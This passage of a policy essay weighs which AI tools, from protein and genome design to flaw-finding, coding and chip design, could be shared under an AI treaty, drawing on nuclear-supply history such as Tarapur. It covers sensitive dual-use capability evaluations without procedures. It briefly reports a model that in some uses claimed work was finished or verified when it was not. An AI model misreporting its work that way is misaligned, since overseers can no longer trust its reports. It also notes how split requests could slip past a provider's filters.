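Biological design tools are narrow, but many are dual-use. A protein-design program proposes sequences of amino acids that should fold into a useful shape or bind to a chosen target. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than designs from earlier methods. Genome models handle much longer stretches of DNA. Researchers used two of them, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

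Nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed. Chan and colleagues stress that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. A pathogen that could cause a disaster would need several other traits, such as the ability to spread between people and evade the immune system. They also cite work suggesting that Evo 2's successful virus designs stayed close to known viruses.

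Still, a small change can be enough to turn a design tool from a permitted use to a prohibited one. In one experiment, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery program that normally avoided toxic molecules. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons, though somebody would have had to make and test them.

Many of these tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Among 57 of the most advanced, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component. Of the tools judged potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. Withholding an ordinary design tool would therefore protect hardly anyone, but a tool far enough ahead of the public ones to give its supplier leverage would also carry more risk.

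### Leaving dangerous data out

Some developers try to make a biological model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protection would survive if someone with the weights trained the model further.

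Researchers measured Evo 2's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a sequence well. After less than an hour of further training on one H100 chip, using data that included close relatives of an excluded species, Evo 2 handled that species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. It improved much less when the data included only more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, a much longer training run reduced perplexity by only about 20 percent, and in another, an even longer run made no significant difference.

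Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. After about 29 chip-hours of further training, the average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without the exclusions. Both correlations were weak, so neither model was a reliable guide to real viruses. The researchers found some relevant information inside Evo 2 even before the further training, which suggests that it had learned part of what its developers meant to leave out.

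Excluding data is therefore a reasonable protection for a hosted tool, which users cannot retrain, but a poor one for shared weights, because the missing genomes are in public databases and even a low-income country could afford the chip time. But none of these experiments involved making a virus, and they tested one fairly small version of Evo 2.

Companies that make DNA to order could add a check before a design becomes a physical molecule by screening each request and refusing hazardous ones. Chan and colleagues warn that many screening systems look for similarity to known hazards and could miss an AI-designed sequence that has the same function but different DNA letters. A government could also make its own DNA, so a treaty would have to put state laboratories under the same screening rules as commercial ones.

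### Novices, specialists and states

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found little benefit for beginners. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the others had only the internet.

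Of the participants with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly hindered people or helped them considerably. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

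The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because the models date from mid-2025 and newer ones make fewer errors. On the other hand, participants had a stocked laboratory, and obtaining the materials would have been a serious obstacle for a real amateur.

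AI helps beginners much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Automation may eventually narrow the gap between planning an experiment and carrying it out. Chan and colleagues describe three tests in which scripts written by an OpenAI model got a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

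All these experiments tested general models, and novices are a poor guide to what states could do. A government that wanted a biological weapon could hire trained virologists, build a secure laboratory and repeat a failed step for years. The practical work that most of Hong's volunteers could not complete would hardly delay it. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI relative to what they can already do, but think that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because states have the staff and equipment to use it. A narrow design tool cannot teach anyone to handle cells, but a state laboratory would already have staff who knew how.

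Some evidence about skilled users comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one general model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without Fable 5's safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models.

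In one exercise that influenced this judgement, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

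Six teams are far too few to measure an effect, and nobody tested the plans on real plants. In other exercises the model rarely produced a new idea, and experts often had to correct its over-optimistic initial plans. But the result is particularly relevant to lagging states, many of which have good general biologists and very few leading specialists. If AI can make up for that shortage in crop protection, it can probably do so to some extent in weapons work. Anthropic similarly concluded in September that a newer version, Mythos 5.1, could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts.

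### Finding software flaws

A tool that finds software flaws is useful both to people who run hospitals or power grids and to people who want to break into them. AISI built a simulated company network to test what current models can do. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

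By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A treaty body that approved the tool in April could therefore have been supervising a noticeably more capable version under the same name a month later.

The simulated networks were easier targets than most important real ones. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and incurred no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the April version could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

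OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on harder targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that this general-purpose model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the first the company had rated so high. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction.

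In a test using 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra also found and exploited two that were previously unknown. In another, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. These results go well beyond AISI's, but they come from the company that sells the model, and breaking a browser on a test machine is easier than staying hidden in a defended network. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

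A lagging state with such a tool could spy on its neighbours or disable their infrastructure. It could also break a tool-only treaty more easily by stealing the weights of a leader's best model, which would be much quicker than training one. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5 without its safeguards, perhaps by stealing the weights. A flaw-finding tool would give more states that level of sophistication.

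The state could also use the tool to attack the treaty's monitoring equipment. In the earlier compliance example, which used invented numbers, a state needed a benefit of 3.9 per period to comply when inspectors had a 0.10 chance of catching it cheating. If the tool helped the state hide its project and halved that chance, the required benefit would rise to about 6.8. The tool might be worth that much to a country with badly protected power stations, but the supplier would have to provide the extra benefit only because its own tool had made cheating harder to detect.

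Mythos Preview and Astra are general models, and it is unclear whether anyone could build a narrow tool that finds software flaws as well as they do. Anthropic says that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, probably comes from general ability, because the company did not optimise the model for such work. If that is typical, a treaty could permit superhuman flaw-finding only by keeping an existing general model behind a narrow service that accepts a program and returns a repair, and the supplier could never safely hand over the weights.

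### Coding and chip design

A coding tool overlaps with the banned project more than any other tool a treaty might permit. Engineers building a general system spend much of their time writing software that prepares data, divides the training among thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. A tool that writes excellent hospital software would probably write this software well too.

Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence of how much current models help with research. In June the company said it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's unpublished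 measures of research speed, but METR, an independent group that tests AI models, reached a similar conclusion.

Those findings concern one of the best-staffed AI companies in the world. A lagging state with thirty good engineers might gain proportionally more, because the tool would supply skills the state lacked entirely, or it might gain less, if none of them could spot the model's mistakes. Nobody has published a test of this, and running one would be among the most useful experiments a treaty's sponsors could fund.

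In the compliance example, even a tool that raised a covert project's chance of success by only half would increase the benefit needed from 3.9 to about 6.2.

Anthropic already withholds some of this help from the public. Its filters on Fable 5 block requests about building the systems that train frontier models or designing AI chips, because it worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. A treaty supplier could copy these filters. They would catch an engineer who asked how to train a large language model, but might miss one who asked separately for a faster file system, a network scheduler and a library for multiplying matrices. To catch the second engineer, the host would need to look at all of a customer's requests together, and many honest software companies would still look suspicious.

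A coding tool could also help a state build tools that suppliers had refused to share. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* claims that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a biological model that outperformed a model 100 times larger that had recently been published in *Science*. Anthropic had not published the details at the time. If the result holds up, restrictions on biological tools would be much less effective once a state had a superhuman coding tool and suitable data.

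A safer offer would be a tool built for a limited job, such as translating a tax office's old programs into a modern language or checking the code that controls a water pump. An engineer could not easily use such a tool to build a system for training AI. Recipients would find it less exciting than a general coding assistant, but it would still save a government a lot of money.

The risk from a chip-design tool depends mostly on who receives it. Kenya could use one to design an AI chip but would need a foreign factory to make it. The treaty could require factories to report such orders, so the tool could be nearly harmless in Kenya. China has its own factories, and a better design might partly make up for older manufacturing machines, so the same tool could be a serious problem there. Suppliers would have good reason to treat the two countries differently, but China would be unlikely to accept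 a rule that singled it out.

### Whether defensive tools reduce the motive to defect

The best argument for sharing some of these tools anyway is that they could make a state feel safer. South Korea started its weapons programme after the United States withdrew troops, and a government that fears attack may want superintelligence for similar reasons. If shared tools protected its hospitals, banks and power grid, the banned system would be less valuable to it. If better defences cut this value from 200 to 150 in the compliance example, the benefit needed to keep the state in the treaty would fall from 3.9 to about 2.2.

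Defensive tools might also be easier to justify to voters in the supplying country. A vaccine that stops an outbreak abroad protects people at home, and a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. They are writing about a world in which companies openly release powerful models, so their argument applies less to a hosted tool with few users. It is still a reason not to assume that a biology tool will help defence as much as attack, since even a good vaccine design protects nobody until someone has tested the vaccine, manufactured it and persuaded people to take it.

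The defensive argument is hardest to make for flaw-finding, because defenders and attackers want the same information. AISI notes that AI can strengthen both sides, and that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Defenders have the advantage of being able to check a program before releasing it. A repair can also close a flaw for good, but an attacker needs only one computer whose owner has not installed it.

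This is a particular problem for poor countries, which have a handful of incident-response teams between them. If a tool found a thousand flaws in a ministry's computers, the ministry's three technicians might not have time to fix them. The supplier would also have to provide people to install the repairs. Otherwise the country would gain knowledge it could use against others while remaining almost as vulnerable as before.

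The defensive benefit could also disappear if the state used the tool against inspectors. Suppose the tool reduced the value of superintelligence to 150 but halved the chance of detection to 0.05. The benefit needed to secure compliance would then be about 4.3, slightly more than if the supplier had never shared the tool.

The supplier could limit misuse and preserve most of the tool's defensive value by controlling what it sends. If the tool found a flaw in a widely used browser, the supplier would report it to the browser's maker and give the recipient the repair once it was ready. The recipient would then have little time to use the flaw against anyone who updated promptly. For software that only the recipient used, such as the control program for a dam, the supplier could send a full report at once. The supplier would need proof of ownership, because a government could submit a program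 stolen from a neighbour and ask for help securing it.

Inspection tools could do more than even an excellent repair service to ease a government's fear that a rival is secretly building superintelligence. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes AI systems that could review footage from nuclear plants, find signs of diverted material and spot suspicious purchases. An AI treaty could give lagging states similar software for examining data centres' power records and chip orders, including those of the United States and China. Those lagging states could then check the leaders' compliance themselves instead of relying on an inspector's word.

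A cheater could misuse inspection software too, by repeatedly testing and altering its own records until the program found nothing suspicious. The treaty body could limit this by hosting the software, watching for repeated trials and keeping some of the software's methods secret. Governments would use the software to check one another, so it would need enough outside review for them to trust the results.

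### A ranking of tools

The table is ordered by judgement, starting with the tools that offer a typical lagging state the most benefit for the least danger. "Other serious harm" means mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks. The last column assumes that the recipient accepts inspections.

| Rank | Tool | Benefit to a typical lagging state | Closeness to a banned general system | Closeness to other serious harm | How to share it |
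|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather and flood forecasting | High | Very low | Very low | Give away the weights |
| 2 | Narrow medical diagnosis | High | Very low | Low | Give away the weights, with privacy rules |
| 3 | Treaty inspection and export checks | Moderate | Low | Low | Host it and limit repeated trials |
| 4 | Protein design for agreed medical targets | High | Very low | Moderate | Host it, with review of risky requests |
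| 5 | Software repair | High | Moderate | Moderate | Send repairs and help to install them |
| 6 | Genome design | Moderate | Very low | High | Deliver finished results for approved projects |
| 7 | AI-chip design | Low without a chip industry | High for states with factories | Low | Share only for approved designs |
| 8 | Unrestricted flaw-finding | Moderate | High, through theft and tampering | Very high | Do not share |
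| 9 | Unrestricted coding | Very high | Very high | High | Do not share; offer limited coding tools |

Unrestricted coding ranks last despite its great value because it could directly help a state build the banned system and recreate several of the other tools. Someone more worried about pandemics than superintelligence would reasonably rank genome design last. Protein design could also move down quickly if laboratories showed that AI could turn protein designs into dangerous organisms with little expert help, so the treaty body should review the list at least once a year.

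## Rival suppliers and the risk of being cut off

Even a supplier that chooses its tools carefully may have little to bargain with if the recipient can get something similar elsewhere without accepting the treaty's conditions, or doubts that the supplier will keep delivering. Having several suppliers eases the recipient's fear of being cut off, but it also lets a recipient that cheats replace what it loses.

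### Soviet and American competition

Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union helped start nuclear sharing in the 1950s. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, traces Atoms for Peace to Soviet attempts to shame the United States. Washington hoped the programme would keep its allies loyal and attract new ones. Moscow tried to offer more through its own programme. The two then cooperated on the IAEA because the spread of nuclear technology threatened their dominance over smaller states.

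*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) gives smaller exporters a larger role. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden already knew how to build reactors and had few reservations about selling them, so the superpowers became suppliers partly to gain some control over a trade they could not stop. The two explanations are compatible. In both, the superpowers shared technology because they feared what other suppliers would do, which gave buyers a good deal of power.

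India used that power skilfully. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would not say whether they had a Soviet deal, and later told the Americans what Moscow could offer. India also told Britain enough about its talks with France to worry British officials, and Britain supplied the design for India's first reactor on better terms than the French had offered. With so many sellers competing, India could refuse international inspections and accept only separate arrangements with each supplier.

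Romania turned down almost exactly the kind of offer a technology-sharing bargain would make. In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered it a light water reactor if it would use Soviet fuel and return the spent fuel. Romania's leaders wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and they could also negotiate with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The proposal from Canada was so generous that the head of Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract for five reactors of a type that produces more plutonium than the Soviet one.

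In 1978 a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for handling used nuclear fuel. The company charged less than its American competitor and accepted less intrusive inspections. Romanian scientists used the chambers to extract plutonium in 1985.

### The suppliers' cartel

India's 1974 nuclear test led the superpowers to restrain this competition. In 1975 they began to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Gheorghe describes as a cartel that fixed conditions of sale. Under its January 1976 guidelines, members would refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and would require inspections of any they did sell. They could still compete to sell reactors. France and West Germany opposed joining at first, but gave in to pressure from Washington and Moscow.

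The Americans had learned from dealing with South Korea that it could be easier to influence sellers than a buyer. They first suggested a multinational reprocessing plant as an alternative to the French one. South Korea was enthusiastic because it hoped to play the two offers against each other. Washington then concentrated on the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw its offer if somebody compensated it, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Members of an AI treaty might similarly have to pay a rival developer to stop selling a tool, which could cost less than outbidding it in every recipient country.

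Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014, seven did so before 1975, two between 1975 and 1990, and one, North Korea, after the Cold War. She attributes much of the slowdown in proliferation to the suppliers' cartel.

A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on diplomatic history, offers a simpler explanation, which is that suppliers learned from India's test how dangerous their exports could be and would have become more careful even without the cartel. Ten countries are too few to settle the question. The case histories do show some buyers losing specific deals, so the cartel probably had some effect. But France still sold Romania its chambers two years after the guidelines.

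Suppliers outside the group could do much more damage. Pakistan's enrichment technology reached both North Korea and Iran, and a determined buyer may need only one such supplier.

Gheorghe expects a cartel to weaken when the great powers are intense rivals, because each gains by undercutting the others' conditions. By 2019 China was selling reactors to Pakistan against the group's rules, and Saudi Arabia was collecting competing bids for its own nuclear programme. But she quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs as writing that the United States and the Soviet Union ran the group together without interruption for the rest of the Cold War. That period included the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the missile disputes of the early 1980s. Serious rivals can evidently maintain a cartel if both fear what their customers might build.

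### Competing offers of AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, models, security and applications, so that other countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology. Dennis and colleagues had noted earlier that year that people associated with his administration favoured spreading American AI to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. The programme requires buyers to obey American export controls, but not to give up building general systems.

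Three days after Trump's order, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see the proposal as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules and speed up the flow of technology to China and its allies. Their suspicion is unsurprising, since they oppose any AI arms control agreement with China. A developing country could treat the proposal, which did not require members to renounce general systems either, as a competing bid.

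*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that this rivalry makes it harder for poorer countries to choose allies and suppliers. Middle powers also matter less as AI suppliers than as aid donors, so poorer countries have few alternatives to the two leaders. The paper suggests that India could use its huge market to demand both access to the best models and the means to develop its own, much as it bargained over reactors in 1955. But a tool-only treaty would have to withhold the means to build a general system.

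States can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these were about four months behind the best closed models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The developer of an open model cannot make a government accept inspections, and cannot take the model back if the government cheats.

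A hosted tool loses most of its deterrent value if free models are only a few months behind it. Suppose the latest version of a tool is worth 10 a year to a state, and each year's version is worth 3 more than the last. A state that broke the treaty and switched to a free model would lose only 1 a year if that model were four months behind, or 1.75 if it were seven months behind. In the earlier compliance example, a state had to lose 3.9 per period to be deterred. If a period is a year, the supplier would need a lead of about sixteen months.

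These invented numbers may understate the supplier's leverage in some fields. Four months matter a great deal to a power company if attackers have the newer model. A specialised medical tool might have no close open equivalent. A country also needs chips to run a free model for millions of people, so suppliers could still withhold computing power. But the lag limits how long a restricted general model stays exclusive. If the British estimate also applied to restricted models, open ones would match the April 2026 cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview between August and November that year.

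### A treaty with both the United States and China

If a treaty bound only the United States and its allies, Chinese developers could go on releasing stronger open models. A lagging state could then stay outside the treaty, keep its freedom to build general systems, and still download most of what members received.

A treaty that bound both countries would stop their developers from training general models above the agreed limit. Open general models would then improve much more slowly, but so would the closed ones that suppliers offered. Unless the treaty also restricted the release of weights, open models would probably catch up within months, and nobody could recall those already released. The suppliers' lasting advantage would come from narrow tools, which they could keep improving, and from chips.

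To turn that advantage into leverage, the United States and China would have to agree not to undercut each other's conditions. They could copy the nuclear group's approach to reactors, letting companies compete on price and quality but requiring the same inspections everywhere. They would also have to stop supplying any state the treaty body suspended. Developers in France, South Korea or the Gulf could still supply that state, so the two countries would need those developers' governments to join the agreement, perhaps in return for a share of the market.

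Such an agreement would worry honest recipients. India saw IAEA safeguards as a way for the haves to keep the have-nots down, and a joint American and Chinese cartel would invite the same complaint. A government that the cartel cut off unfairly would have no other supplier.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India's experience at Tarapur, a power station near Bombay, gives lagging states a good reason to worry about supply. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for the station's two American reactors until 1993. India promised to run them only on American fuel (The American Presidency Project, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*) and accepted inspections there.

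India made its 1974 explosive with plutonium from a reactor other than Tarapur, whose fuel it had not reprocessed. The test nevertheless led Congress to pass the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. After a grace period of up to two years, most countries without recognised nuclear weapons could receive American fuel only if they put all their peaceful nuclear facilities under inspection. The 1963 agreement contained no such condition. India answered that it would accept inspections everywhere when all other states did, including the nuclear powers.

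Deliveries became unreliable well before the grace period ended. In April 1978 Carter had to overrule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send 7.6 tonnes of uranium to India. The Indian plant that made Tarapur's fuel ran out of fresh uranium in mid-December, and the commission did not issue the next export licence until 23 March 1979.

India applied for two more shipments of uranium, each enough for about a year, in September 1978 and August 1979. The United States held them back while it pressed for wider inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980). It relented largely because it wanted closer ties with India given the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran.

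Even then the president could not simply deliver the fuel. The regulator had voted unanimously against the licences, as Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Carter overruled it again in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980) and authorised 39.7 tonnes. Both chambers of Congress had to object to stop the shipments. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against them, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. If two of those 48 senators had changed sides, the United States would have stopped supplying the fuel seventeen years into a thirty-year promise.

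The used fuel at Tarapur also gave India leverage over its supplier. It contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, over 120 times the amount the IAEA treats as significant. India considered itself bound by its promises only while American fuel kept arriving. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told a Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, 1980) that the plutonium was a kind of hostage and that India's position amounted to blackmail. He added that India would be free to use the plutonium after 1993 in any case.

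Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, wanted to send the fuel. He warned that India might otherwise reprocess the fuel it had, withdraw from inspections, and turn to the Soviet Union as its supplier. Senator Abraham Ribicoff objected that other countries would demand the same exemption. Both concerns were reasonable, because supplying the fuel preserved inspections at one power station but also showed other states that the United States would make exceptions to its new law for an important country.

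In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi resolved the dispute by letting France supply the fuel instead, according to ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium*. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* reports that American officials had identified France as a non-American, non-Soviet option by late 1979. Tarapur remained under inspection, but despite four years of pressure, India never accepted the inspection of all its nuclear facilities that Congress wanted.

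The law also unsettled allies. In 1980 Carter exempted the European Atomic Energy Community from one of the law's export conditions for another year, and told Congress that continued cooperation was essential to showing that the United States was a reliable partner. Defenders of the law could fairly say that India's test had revealed a danger nobody foresaw in 1963, and that a supplier must be able to respond to such discoveries. The suppliers of an AI tool would say the same if they found that it could help to design a virus. But to the recipient, a new condition on an old agreement looks much the same whether the supplier's motive is safety or politics.

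### Changing American rules for AI

American rules on AI chips have changed faster than the rules on nuclear fuel did. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes could not buy them. All other countries, including India, Poland and Brazil, could buy only limited quantities. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

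Policy towards China moved back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said that China could also buy the more powerful H200, with the American government taking 25 percent. In November 2026 he suggested selling China Blackwell chips in a few years. That month the United States also imposed licence requirements on five other countries.

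A Brazilian official planning a data centre would have expected a limit on chips in January 2025, no such limit after May, and a licence requirement from November 2026. Brazil had not broken any agreement with the United States, while China, the main target of the controls, had gained access to better chips. A lagging state could reasonably conclude that its good behaviour had little effect on how the United States treated it.

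Private companies also decide who may use the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, a group that Dodge and Hochberg call a "privileged class of defenders". Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. In September OpenAI similarly restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions.

These restrictions had good safety reasons behind them. But people defending a hospital or power grid outside the selected groups had to wait, even though attackers might soon have similar tools. If a company refused a government access, that government would have no treaty right to it and no international body to hear an appeal. The government could offer to accept inspections, but the company would not have to change its answer.

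### Access that is easy to withdraw

A supplier needs to be able to cut off benefits when a recipient cheats, but that ability also makes honest recipients insecure. Dennis and colleagues point out that leading states may see recipients' dependence as an advantage. Recipients can respond by finding technology that nobody can take away.

In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new contracts for enriched uranium and made some existing ones, including Brazil's, conditional. The following year Brazil turned to a rival supplier, signing an agreement with West Germany that included enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors. Brazil already wanted control over its own fuel, and the American decision strengthened the case for it.

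The compliance example can show the harm from an unreliable supplier. Suppose that in each period the supplier has a chance s of cutting off a compliant state for an unrelated reason, and that the state then starts a covert project. The other numbers stay the same, so the project is worth about 22 to the state when it begins. The state must compare cheating immediately with complying until the supplier cuts it off.

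| Chance of an unjustified cut-off per period | Benefit needed per period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 |
| 0.10 | 5.7 |
| 0.20 | 7.9 |

If the state faces a 10 percent risk of being cut off in each period, the supplier has to provide nearly 50 percent more to keep it from defecting. The state will still start to build once it is cut off, which has a 52 percent chance of happening within seven periods.

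A guarantee could remove this risk, but it could also protect a state that cheats. If the guarantee meant that a breach led to a cut-off only half the time, the threshold would double to 7.7, which is worse than no guarantee and a 10 percent risk of an unjustified cut-off. A useful guarantee has to make unjustified cut-offs harder without also hindering justified ones.

### Making supply more dependable

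The simplest remedy is a long contract that later laws cannot change. The Tarapur agreement was meant to last thirty years, but a new law disrupted it after fifteen. A treaty could require members to apply new conditions only to new agreements, but a future legislature could ignore that promise. Suppliers would also want an exception for newly discovered dangers, which would cover almost anything if they could decide for themselves what counts as a danger.

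A reserve of older tools, modeled on the nuclear fuel bank, would keep hospitals running if supply stopped. But a reserve version of general-purpose software might be no better than a free download once it was more than seven months old, so whoever held the reserve would have to update it regularly.

Having several suppliers protects a state from the politics of any one of them. Tarapur is a useful precedent because India could switch to France as its supplier while the station stayed under inspection. An AI treaty could require a second supplier to take over if the first stopped for reasons unrelated to compliance. Both suppliers would have to apply the same conditions, or a cheater could choose the least demanding seller, as Romania did. Suppliers would also have to agree on whether a cut-off was justified, and rivals such as the United States and China would often disagree.

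A treaty could publish the only permitted grounds for a cut-off, such as a covert training run or the expulsion of inspectors, and exclude disputes over trade or unrelated foreign policy. An outside panel could review the evidence before a suspension became permanent. This would reassure honest states, but governments that detect cheating through spies or intercepted messages may be unwilling to show a panel how they know. A recipient could also design its project to fall just outside the listed grounds.

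Clear rules would not end every argument either. In 1980 two parts of the US government disagreed about the same paragraph of a law that was barely two years old. The State Department believed that the two Tarapur applications fell within the law's grace period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that Congress had wanted a firm deadline, with what it called a "guillotine" effect, and that India had missed it.
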